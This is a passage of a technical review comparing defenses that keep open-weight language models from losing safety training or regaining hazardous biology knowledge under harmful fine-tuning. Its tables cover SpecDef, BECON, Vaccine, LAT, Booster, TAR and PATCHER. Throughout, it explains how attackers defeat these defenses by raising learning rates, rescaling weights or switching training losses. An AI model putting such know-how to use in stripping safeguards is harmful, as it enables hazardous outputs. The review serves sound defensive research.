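With $\|g\|=1$ and $\lambda=10$, the guaranteed drop is 0.05 per step. If a defense cuts the gradient to 0.1, the guaranteed drop falls to 0.0005. But if it also cuts the curvature to 0.1, the attacker can raise the learning rate from 0.1 to 10, which restores the drop to 0.05. Each step then moves the weights by 1 instead of 0.1, which may damage the model's other abilities.

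Rosati and colleagues consider naive flattening unlikely to work, because lower curvature allows larger stable learning rates. They also reject trying to slow fine-tuning by leaving the model in a bad local minimum, because such minima are rare in deep networks, hard to find and easy to escape. They reject moving the model farther from weights that suit the harmful task as well, because a pre-trained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks. In their view, the remaining option is to raise the curvature.

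*Antibody* argues that if the loss on harmful data is flat, harmful examples in a customer's dataset have small gradients and contribute almost nothing to the first updates, so fine-tuning initially follows the harmless examples. If 20% of a batch is harmful and the harmful gradients are a tenth as long as the rest, they make up about 2% of the combined length. Raising the learning rate would not change this share, because it enlarges the harmless updates too. A higher learning rate is therefore less of a threat to a fine-tuning service than to open weights, where an attacker can train on harmful data alone.

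The attacker's speed also depends on the optimizer. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a uniformly smaller gradient doesn't shorten its steps. At a fixed learning rate, cutting the gradient tenfold reduces the progress per step about a hundredfold for plain gradient descent, but only about tenfold for Adam.

Rosati and colleagues qualify their own objection after examining models defended by earlier methods, including RepNoise, RMU, TAR and the SAM version of NPO. They measured the singular values of each weight matrix, which are how much it stretches vectors in different directions, and found them nearly the same as in the undefended model. So these methods had not made the network sharper or flatter through the size of its weights. But in some runs where a defense held, the gradient became very small and the loss stopped changing.

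Rosati and colleagues suggest that the signals from harmful examples may have lined up with directions that the weight matrices barely stretch. They inferred this from singular values and training behavior, so it remains a hypothesis. If it is right, the loss would be flat for harmful data in particular, while steep directions elsewhere would keep the attacker from raising the learning rate. In the two-coordinate example, the harmful task would lie in the shallow coordinate. This can slow an attacker, but the protection appears fragile. When they moderately increased the curvature of the defended models without changing their outputs, most relearned quickly. The SAM model then reached 60% accuracy on hazardous biology questions in about 70 steps, whereas before the change it had not done so in 510.

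### Raising the curvature on purpose

Their own method, SpecDef (spectral deformation), raises the curvature of the loss as far as possible. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a large factor and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect on the output. They prove that the largest singular value of a weight matrix sets a lower bound on the largest curvature of the loss, so increasing it enough makes the loss curve extremely sharply in some directions.

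In theory, the benefit depends on the optimizer. For the fastest methods that use only gradients, the number of steps that guarantees a given loss grows with the square root of the largest curvature. A hundredfold increase in curvature therefore raises the guaranteed number of steps tenfold, though an attack may need fewer. The practical argument for SpecDef is that it pushes the highest stable learning rate below the level at which updates have any effect. Many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about $10^{-6}$.

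Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to five layers of a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. With a factor of 10,000, every relearning run diverged at all five learning rates they tried, from $10^{-6}$ to $3\times10^{-5}$. They counted a run as diverged when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, had doubled. Before fine-tuning, even a factor of a billion changed scores on general benchmarks by no more than a point. Optimizers that take curvature into account did not overcome the defense either. Muon performed best of these, but it still diverged at a factor of 100,000.

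An increase in curvature that is too small to make training diverge can help the attacker. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the ordinary Llama model needed 293 steps of harmful fine-tuning to exceed a harmful score of 60%. With a factor of 1,000, it needed 33. On the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model, the same factor cut the number of steps from 580 to 16 at the lowest learning rate tested. A weight change of a given length has a larger effect on the output, which speeds up training until it becomes unstable. Making every harmful fine-tuning run on Llama diverge required a factor of one million.

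SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, a serious drawback for an open model because many people download such models to adapt them. The limit that Rosati and colleagues proved also applies to SpecDef, so an informed attacker can restore the original fine-tuning speed with an amount of work that grows linearly with model size. They therefore recommend such methods for preventing the accidental loss of safeguards, and say that the extra work would deter only attackers with little skill or money.

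### The same model can be flat or sharp

SpecDef exploits the flaw described earlier, that rescaling a network's weights changes its sharpness without changing the function it computes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this flaw to criticize flatness as an explanation of why networks perform well on new data.

Suppose a network with weights $a$ and $b$ computes $abx$ and should output 1 when $x=1$. The weight pairs $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ both bring the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ to zero, and they give the same output for every input. The largest curvature at these minima is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second, so the second needs a learning rate about 50 times lower. This wouldn't slow an attacker in this example, because training at the lower rate takes as few steps as before. SpecDef can slow training because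 it steepens some directions and leaves others shallow.

Dinh and colleagues proved that, in networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity, rescaling the weights can make any minimum with nonzero curvature arbitrarily sharp. If flatness instead means the volume of the connected region in which the loss stays low, every minimum is infinitely flat. They could not show the same problem for one measure, which is based on the worst weight change within a random subspace.

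A flatness score therefore depends on the particular weights that represent a function as well as on the function itself, so two defended models can behave identically but differ in sharpness. An attacker can also rescale the released weights before fine-tuning them. Dinh and colleagues note that researchers have already used rescaling to move networks to regions where they train faster. The score is more informative about people who fine-tune the released weights in the ordinary way, because the curvature at those weights limits their learning rate.

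The radius in SAM has the same problem. In the example, changing $b$ by 0.1 changes the first network's output by 10%, but it can reduce the second's to zero. Adaptive SAM corrects for this only partly, as Müller, Rolnick and colleagues (2023) point out in *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*.

Their experiments cast further doubt on whether flatness explains SAM's benefits. They perturbed only the scale and shift parameters of a network's normalization layers, typically about 0.1% of its weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, a wide residual network trained this way reached 84.2% accuracy, compared with 83.1% for ordinary SAM and 80.7% without SAM. Yet the restricted version reduced sharpness less than ordinary SAM did. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) likewise found, in synthetic tasks, that both sharp and flat models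 can generalize perfectly. These results concern accuracy, but they also give reason to doubt that flatness is why a SAM-trained model resists relearning.

### Condition numbers and plateaus

Since the number of steps depends on the ratio of curvatures, a defender could try to raise that ratio for harmful tasks alone. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, analyze this for an attacker who leaves the released network unchanged and trains a new final layer on its hidden states. With a squared loss, the Hessian for that layer is, up to a constant factor,

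$$H=X^{\top}X,$$

where each row of $X$ is the hidden state for one training example. Two examples with hidden states $(10,0)$ and $(0,1)$ give curvatures of 100 and 1, as in the slow case above.

A model is called immunized if training on its hidden states, rather than directly on the inputs, gives a much larger condition number for the harmful task and no increase for the original task. The model must also perform well on the original task. If the inputs for both tasks vary mainly along the same directions, a linear network cannot slow training on one task and speed it up on the other. Harmful and harmless requests to a chatbot share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so their inputs could overlap heavily in this way.

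Zheng and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers, using car recognition as a stand-in for the harmful task. In a vision transformer, the condition number for cars rose about eightfold, and the condition number for ImageNet, the original task, fell to about a third of its earlier value. ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.8%. In ResNet18, a smaller network, the condition number for cars rose only 2.4-fold, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4%.

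This protection is weak. For a squared loss, an attacker can compute the best final layer with an exact formula instead of using gradient descent. An attacker can also train the earlier layers, which changes the hidden states the defense depends on.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, identify a more basic gap. The usual convergence result gives only an upper limit on the remaining error, so the actual error can fall much faster. In the two-coordinate example, the condition number is 100 wherever training starts. One step removes the error if it is all in the steep coordinate, whereas training is slow if it is all in the shallow coordinate, where an error of the same size produces a gradient only a hundredth as large. An attack is therefore slow only if the harmful gradients are small and the condition number is high.

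They make this precise with a lower bound on the harmful loss. For all but the smallest stable learning rates, and a condition number $\kappa$ above 2, it has the form

$$L_T-L^*\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{3T}(L_0-L^*)\;-\;\sum_i c_i\,\|\nabla L(\theta_i)\|^2.$$

Here $L_T$ is the loss after $T$ steps, $L^*$ is its minimum, and the $c_i$ are positive numbers that depend on $\kappa$ and the learning rate. After 100 steps, the first term is 5% of the initial gap if $\kappa=100$ and 97% if $\kappa=10{,}000$. But if the gradients along the way are large, the second term can cancel the first.

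The proof assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction, which isn't true of a language model. Under that assumption, the loss is at most $\|g\|^2/(2\mu)$ above its minimum, where $g$ is the gradient and $\mu$ is the smallest curvature. The loss can then be 3 above its minimum with a gradient of only 0.1 if $\mu$ is below about 0.0017. Such a plateau, where the loss is high but almost flat, requires very low curvature in some direction, while the learning-rate limit requires high curvature in another.

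Their method, BECON, adds two kinds of terms to the safety loss. One is similar to Booster's penalty on the progress of a single harmful step, but gives more weight to the examples that respond most. The other tries to raise the condition number. Calculating this number exactly takes too much computation for a language model, so BECON splits each harmful batch into small groups and computes a gradient for each. It then lengthens the longest of these gradients and shortens the shortest. With batches of 16 in groups of four, this estimate of the curvature uses only four gradients.

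An ablation on Llama-2-7B tested the terms separately, with fine-tuning on math problems and 20% harmful data:

| Safety training | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 |
| With the condition-number terms | 20.1 |
| With the plateau term | 10.4 |
| With both | 3.7 |

Small gradients mattered more than the condition number, though combining the two worked best. Nguyen and colleagues also report that directly adapting Zheng and colleagues' method to language models gave no improvement over ordinary safety training.

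BECON's protection weakened as the attacks grew stronger. After five passes over purely harmful data with LoRA, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, its harmful score was 1.0. Raising the rate to $5\times10^{-5}$ increased the score to 34.3, and training for 100 passes at the original rate increased it to 52.5. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it. This fits their bound, which limits the attacker only if the gradients stay small along the whole path. The plateau term covers only one short step beyond the current weights.

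### What this predicts for activation training

Vaccine and latent adversarial training don't set the curvature or the gradient of the harmful loss with respect to the weights, but they can affect both indirectly. For a single input $x$ to a linear layer, the norm of the weight gradient is

$$\|\nabla_W L\|=\|g_z\|\,\|x\|,$$

where $g_z$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. If $\|g_z\|=0.2$ and $\|x\|=5$, the weight gradient has norm 1, and halving either factor halves it.

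If targeted LAT makes the harmful loss less sensitive to changes in the hidden states, it also shrinks the attacker's gradient in the layers that produce those states. Vaccine trains on the safety loss instead, so it affects the harmful gradient less directly. Any slowdown in the attacker's fine-tuning would be a side effect of either method, because, unlike Booster, neither directly penalizes progress on the harmful loss.

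There is also no reason to expect either method to keep the curvature of the harmful loss high. Training a model to tolerate shifts should flatten its safety loss, and if the harmful loss becomes flatter too, an attacker can use a higher learning rate. The theory therefore predicts at most a delay, which a higher learning rate would shorten. The relearning tests by Sheshadri and colleagues showed little sign of even that delay.

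Nguyen and colleagues' tests of Vaccine with purely harmful data are consistent with this prediction, but they don't show a clear difference between the two families. Vaccine's harmful score was 1.6 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 35.6 at $5\times10^{-5}$ and 54.4 at $10^{-4}$. Booster and BECON, which, unlike Vaccine, directly penalize the attacker's progress, both scored about 34 at the middle rate, and 49.1 and 47.9 at the highest. The tests didn't include an undefended model, so we can't tell how much any of the three defenses slowed the attack.

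## Which approach has held up better in direct tests

In most tests that include both families, a method that perturbs weights has done best, usually one that simulates a long attack. But the best method varies between tests, and strong attacks have beaten every defense. No study has tested all of Vaccine, latent adversarial training (LAT), SAM, Booster, TAR and PATCHER against the same fine-tuning attack. The table lists which of these methods, or close variants, each study covers.

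| Study | What the attack removes | Methods that perturb hidden states | Methods that perturb weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* | Refusals | Vaccine; LAT against prompts only | Booster, TAR, PATCHER |
| Hossain and colleagues | Refusals | LAT, T-Vaccine | Booster, TAR |
| Akram and colleagues | Refusals | Vaccine | Booster |
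| Che and colleagues | Unlearning, refusals | LAT | TAR |
| Rosati and colleagues | Unlearning | None | NPO with SAM, TAR |

### Refusals after full-parameter fine-tuning

The most detailed comparison comes from the PATCHER team. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, to follow instructions and then gave it safety training with each method in turn. Their standard attack fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 math problems, or eight passes over the data. Another model, Qwen3-Max, scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

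They repeated the attack with harmful examples from two other collections, PKU-SafeRLHF and Toxic-DPO, and on Llama-3-8B. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench requests, averaged over five runs.

| Safety training | Qwen, BeaverTails attack | Qwen, PKU-SafeRLHF attack | Qwen, Toxic-DPO attack | Llama-3-8B, BeaverTails attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% |
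| Vaccine | 72.6% | 78.5% | 84.5% | 92.8% |
| Booster | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% | 88.4% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% | 80.8% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% | 56.4% |

In the standard attack on Qwen, PATCHER cut the rate to about a third of what it was after plain safety training. Booster made no clear difference, and Vaccine did worse than plain training. The ranking was the same on two other sets of harmful requests.

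PATCHER's simulated attacks had used BeaverTails, and the standard attack drew on a separate part of the same collection. On less familiar data PATCHER's lead over plain training shrank, from 38 points to 33 with PKU-SafeRLHF and 5 with Toxic-DPO. (After the Toxic-DPO attack it still led by 10 and 14 points on the other two sets of requests.)

TAR's last place on Qwen is weak evidence against it, because that version had only 250 safety updates, while the other methods had 15,000. For Llama-3-8B, the developers ran out of memory, so they used the model that Tamirisa and colleagues had released. That model did better than plain training on two of the three sets of requests and worse on the third.

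Vaccine's result is harder to explain. The developers tried eight radii between 0.1 and 200 and chose 20. At a radius of 0.1, Vaccine should be almost the same as plain safety training, so they should have found a version that performed about as well. Perhaps they chose the radius by some other criterion, or their implementation differs from plain training in another way. Either way, 72.6% is a poor guide to how Vaccine performs in general.

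### The same test with other judges

The developers also had four other models judge answers from the standard attack. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the three sets of requests.

| Judge | Plain | Vaccine | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 64.3% | 54.9% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 49.6% | 38.2% | 16.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 51.5% | 35.1% | 15.7% |
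| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 36.1% | 24.5% | 10.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 41.2% | 27.6% | 11.5% |

PATCHER ranks first with every judge, but its lead over plain safety training is 30 points with Qwen3-Max and only 3 to 6 with the others. A lead of 3 to 6 points is not much more than the variation between PATCHER's own runs. Plain training is also well ahead of Booster with the other judges, though the two were close with Qwen3-Max.

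To check Qwen3-Max's judgments, the developers asked a computer science student to label 650 answers. Qwen3-Max labeled 139 (21%) harmful and the student labeled 137, including 108 of the same answers. That agreement is reasonable, but the developers don't report which models wrote the answers. The 21% is close to Qwen3-Max's average for PATCHER and far below its 51% for plain training, so the sample may contain few answers from the plainly trained model, where the judges disagree most.

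### When the attacker changes the settings

The standard attack used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the same as PATCHER's simulated attacks. Higher rates did more damage:

| Learning rate | Plain | Vaccine | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 51.1% | 64.3% | 54.9% | 88.1% | 20.9% |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 57.3% | 64.9% | 58.3% | 89.4% | 44.7% |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 79.9% | 68.3% | 82.4% | 90.4% | 64.4% |
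| $10^{-4}$ | 70.2% | 77.3% | 69.7% | 80.4% | 59.1% |

Doubling the attacker's learning rate more than doubled the attack success rate against PATCHER, while the rate after plain training rose by only 6 points. PATCHER still did best at every learning rate, but above $10^{-5}$ its lead over plain training was only 11 to 16 points. At $5\times10^{-5}$, Vaccine beat both plain training and Booster, so the ranking of the weaker methods also depends on the learning rate.

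The learning rate also affects comparisons between LoRA and full-parameter attacks. With LoRA at rank 32 and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the attack success rate was only 1.3% after plain training, 0.4% for Booster and 0.7% for PATCHER. At $5\times10^{-5}$, the rates were 67.5%, 62.7% and 61.0%. A LoRA attack is weak at a learning rate that suits full-parameter training, which helps explain why Hossain and colleagues, who tuned the learning rate for each attack, found LoRA nearly as harmful as full-parameter training.

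With LoRA, Vaccine also did worse than plain training, at 16.5% with the lower learning rate and 78.7% with the higher one, so the switch to full-parameter attacks cannot fully explain its poor results. The Vaccine model also learned the math problems better than the others, solving 22.1% of them at the higher learning rate, compared with 9.0% after plain training. It may have learned faster from all of the data, including the harmful examples.

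Changing the attack's training loss nearly eliminated PATCHER's lead. When the attack began with a preference loss and ended with ordinary fine-tuning, its average success rate in one version was 44.6% against PATCHER and 46.8% after plain training. In another version, the rates were 42.1% and 40.7%. Vaccine and Booster did much worse, with rates between 62% and 83%.

### Latent adversarial training against prompts

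None of these fine-tuning tests includes LAT. The PATCHER paper compares LAT with the other methods only on jailbreaks, which leave the weights unchanged. The three attacks were an automated search for adversarial strings, prompts that contain examples of compliance, and a second model that keeps rewriting the request. The table gives their success rates on AdvBench.

| Safety training | String search | Examples in the prompt | Rewritten requests |
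|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.5% | 12.0% | 95.5% |
| Vaccine | 85.0% | 52.5% | 99.5% |
| Booster | 44.0% | 9.0% | 85.5% |
| TAR | 67.5% | 40.5% | 100.0% |
| LAT | 47.0% | 6.5% | 55.0% |
| PATCHER | 15.0% | 1.5% | 53.5% |

PATCHER was clearly better than LAT against the string search and about as good against rewritten requests. This is surprising, because jailbreaks are the kind of attack LAT handles best. In the image experiments by Zhang and colleagues, training on perturbed inputs protected against altered images much better than SAM did. But PATCHER's weight changes come from 300 steps of training and are far larger than SAM's, which may be why they carry over better to changed inputs.

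The comparison is a limited test of LAT. The developers cite the original 2024 method, not the later targeted version that had done well against jailbreaks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also ran their string search for only 50 rounds, and a longer search might reduce PATCHER's lead.

Vaccine and TAR also did worse than plain training against prompts, before any fine-tuning attack. Their refusals were already weaker, so some of their poor results after fine-tuning may come from that initial weakness rather than a faster loss of safety.

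### Attackers who search for the best settings

In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom. Their automated search tried learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ and trained for up to 1,024 steps on 1,350 harmful examples. For each attack, they kept the most harmful result that preserved the model's general ability.

*TamperBench* tested 21 models, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by other teams. One of the five was trained with LAT and another with TAR. Che and colleagues had also attacked versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to refuse with LAT and TAR, and found all of them vulnerable to tampering. After the malicious attacks in *TamperBench*, the LAT model refused about a tenth of harmful requests, about the same as the undefended model, while the TAR model refused 38%.

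TAR's advantage came with a large loss of general capability. Its worst-case harmfulness score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model, but even before any attack it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Some of this loss was due to formatting, since 22% of its responses did not give the letter of an answer, but more lenient grading raised its score to only 24%.

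They then trained seven defenses themselves, using the settings from the original papers, on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. None of them withstood the full set of attacks:

- **T-Vaccine**, the version of Vaccine that perturbs selected layers, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 38% and 46% to under 10%. Average harmfulness under malicious attack was still at least 0.70.
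- **Booster** left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
- **TAR** lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

T-Vaccine's low scores may not mean its design is flawed. Its original tests measured ability only after the model was fine-tuned on a task, so its developers may not have tried to preserve general ability before that step.

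Defenses did better against a weaker attack, which allowed at most 64 steps of 16 examples each on data that was 2% harmful, or about 20 harmful examples in total. For this test, Hossain and colleagues also tuned the settings of Booster and a variant of TAR. Booster lowered the post-attack harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The TAR variant lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, all of these models scored at least 0.82.

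Booster may therefore be useful, at least for some models, to a company whose customers upload data with a few harmful examples. T-Vaccine was not tuned in the same way, so we can't tell whether perturbing hidden states would work as well against weak attacks.

One of the benchmark's nine attacks manipulates the model's internal representations without fine-tuning, and it did comparatively little damage to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

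The benchmark's conclusions have changed. An earlier abstract by Hossain and colleagues listed Triplet, a method that groups the hidden states of harmful prompts together, as a leading defense. In the current version, which calls the method CRL, it reduces the harm from harmless fine-tuning but makes almost no difference under malicious attack.

### Relearning hazardous knowledge

TAR did much better when it protected unlearning. In the unlearning tests by Che and colleagues, the strongest attack raised the TAR model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 28% to only 36%. Models trained with the other methods all ended at 57% or more. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the TAR model's accuracy by more than 10 points.

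But the TAR model could barely hold a conversation. It scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, which grades longer written answers, while the original model scored 0.78 and the lowest possible score is 0.10. Most of the damage did not show up on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, where accuracy fell only from 64% to 54%. Because of this damage, Che and colleagues consider the model's resistance unremarkable.

However, the TAR model's incoherence does not fully explain its resistance to relearning. A model trained to unlearn with gradient difference was just as incoherent, with an MT-Bench score of 0.13, yet the strongest attack raised its accuracy from 25% to 67%. TAR's training does seem to make relearning harder, but few developers would accept a model this incoherent.

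Those fine-tuning attacks lasted at most 16 steps. Rosati and colleagues attacked versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for up to 510 steps and recorded how many steps each version took to answer 60% of the biology questions correctly. The table gives averages over three runs, and a dash marks a combination they did not run.

| Method | Accuracy before | $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
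|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 48% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Representation rerouting | 25% | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 26% | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | Not reached | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 28% | Not reached | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| Gradient difference | 23% | Not reached | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pre-training (different base model) | 41% | – | – | Not reached | 126 |

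At the lowest learning rate, five of the unlearned models in the table seem to resist relearning, but at $10^{-5}$ each of them fails after an average of 70 steps or fewer. TAR and gradient difference lasted longest. Gradient difference, which simulates no attack during training, took more steps to break than TAR at $5\times10^{-6}$, although its runs varied widely and at least one never reached 60%. TAR could resist a 16-step attack and still fail this test because it delays relearning without preventing it.

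SAM helped NPO only slightly. The difference between 66 and 73 steps is smaller than the variation between runs, and at a learning rate of $8\times10^{-6}$ both versions needed 46 steps. SAM's clearest benefit came at the lowest learning rate, where accuracy after 510 steps was 45.6% with SAM and 50.6% without. Fan and colleagues reported a much stronger result on Zephyr-7B, although the models and attacks differ.

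The last row shows a model whose developers filtered hazardous biology out of the pre-training data, so it never learned most of the material. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ it reached only 47.6% after 510 steps, and at $3\times10^{-5}$ it took 126 steps, twice as many as TAR. This may be partly because the model learns slowly in general. Rosati and colleagues note that even the unfiltered version needs a learning rate of at least $10^{-5}$ to learn effectively, while Llama learns at a tenth of that. Filtering also requires pre-training the model again, which takes far more compute than any defense in the table.

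The sweep does not include Vaccine or LAT, so it cannot show which family resists relearning better. RMU and rerouting, which act on hidden states, both failed sooner than NPO at $5\times10^{-6}$, but neither trains the model to tolerate perturbations.

### Combining Vaccine with Booster

If the two families protect against different kinds of damage, combining them should work better than using either alone. In the test by Huang and colleagues, the combination did only slightly better than Booster.

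Akram and colleagues tested a similar hybrid on Llama-2-7B. They trained each model for three passes over 5,000 safe answers and then used LoRA to fine-tune it on 500 purely harmful examples. Before the attack, all three models refused every one of ten test prompts. After it the results were:

| Defense | Refusal rate | Moderation score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster | 50% | 0.401 |
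| Hybrid | 20% | 0.315 |

Ten prompts are too few to support Akram and colleagues' suggestion that perturbing hidden states makes the model's output less harmful, while Booster's weight perturbation preserves explicit refusals. With ten prompts, a refusal rate of 50% means five refusals, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 76%. Booster and the hybrid differ by three responses, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 35% of the time if the two were equally good.

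When they trained and tested the hybrid again with identical settings, it refused 40% of the prompts instead of 20%, a change as large as the one from switching Booster to Vaccine. They estimate that distinguishing refusal rates of 50% and 20% would take about 40 prompts per model, and distinguishing 50% from 40% would take several hundred. More prompts alone would not be enough, because a second training run can produce a different model.

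The hybrid's moderation score was more stable, at 0.315 and 0.329 in its two runs. Its advantage over Vaccine and Booster may be real, but each of those was run only once, so we can't tell how much their scores vary.

The Booster penalty may also have been too weak to have much effect. Akram and colleagues set its weight $\lambda$ to 0.001, whereas the PATCHER paper tried values between 5 and 30 and chose 10. With $\lambda=0.001$, the penalty's contribution to each update is at most a thousandth of the combined length of the two harmful gradients it compares. The "Booster" model may therefore be close to one with plain safety training, and the hybrid close to Vaccine alone. If so, the refusal rates of 20% and 40% for the hybrid and 30% for Vaccine all measure nearly the same defense. The study had no undefended model to check this against.

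### Why the rankings disagree

Methods tend to do best in tests by their own developers. Booster lowered the harmful score from 33.7 to 8.3 in its original test but made no clear difference against PATCHER's standard attack or the full-strength attacks in *TamperBench*. Vaccine beat ordinary safety training by up to 10 points in its original film-review tests but did 17 points worse than it in PATCHER's. PATCHER's results come only from its developers. They tuned Vaccine and Booster before comparing them, which many such studies don't do, but the radius they chose for Vaccine shows that tuning a rival method does not guarantee a fair test.

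*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem. Hossain and colleagues cite it as evidence that unreliable tests have led to conclusions about tamper resistance that others contested and overturned. PATCHER's developers cite it to support the point that thorough tests against full-parameter attacks are lacking.

*TamperBench* discards attacks that ruin the model, but PATCHER's tests do not. When PATCHER's developers mixed harmful examples with general instructions instead of math problems, the attack succeeded 70.7% of the time against Booster, but the resulting model scored 14.6% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The Vaccine and TAR models scored about 28%, and only PATCHER, at 41.9%, did better than plain training's 35.7%. Some attacks counted against Booster, Vaccine and TAR in these tests may therefore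 have produced models of little use to an attacker.

TAR's results depend the most on whether it is protecting refusals or unlearning. It was the most resistant unlearning method in Che and colleagues' benchmark and among the most resistant in Rosati and colleagues' sweep, but it protected refusals only modestly in *TamperBench* and in Tamirisa and colleagues' original tests. A model that has only learned to refuse still has the knowledge an attacker wants, so the attacker just has to change how the model responds. LAT's results depend less on this. It gave refusals no visible protection in *TamperBench*, and in the unlearning benchmark, RMU did worse with LAT than without it. LAT's one good result under fine-tuning is the small improvement that Sheshadri and colleagues reported.

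*TamperBench* and the unlearning benchmark by Che and colleagues, the two comparisons by researchers who had not developed TAR or Booster, both favor TAR over LAT. Several of these researchers had worked on LAT, so bias toward their own method probably doesn't explain the result. This is the best evidence that perturbing weights can protect better than perturbing hidden states, but it comes from a model that had lost much of its ability.

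The weight-space methods that stood out, TAR and PATCHER, simulate dozens or hundreds of steps of an attack. Their success isn't evidence that flat minima help in general, because SAM, which directly seeks a flat minimum, barely slowed relearning in the sweep by Rosati and colleagues. Booster, which simulates a single step, helped only against weak attacks. How closely the training perturbation resembles a real attack seems to matter more than whether it changes weights or hidden states.
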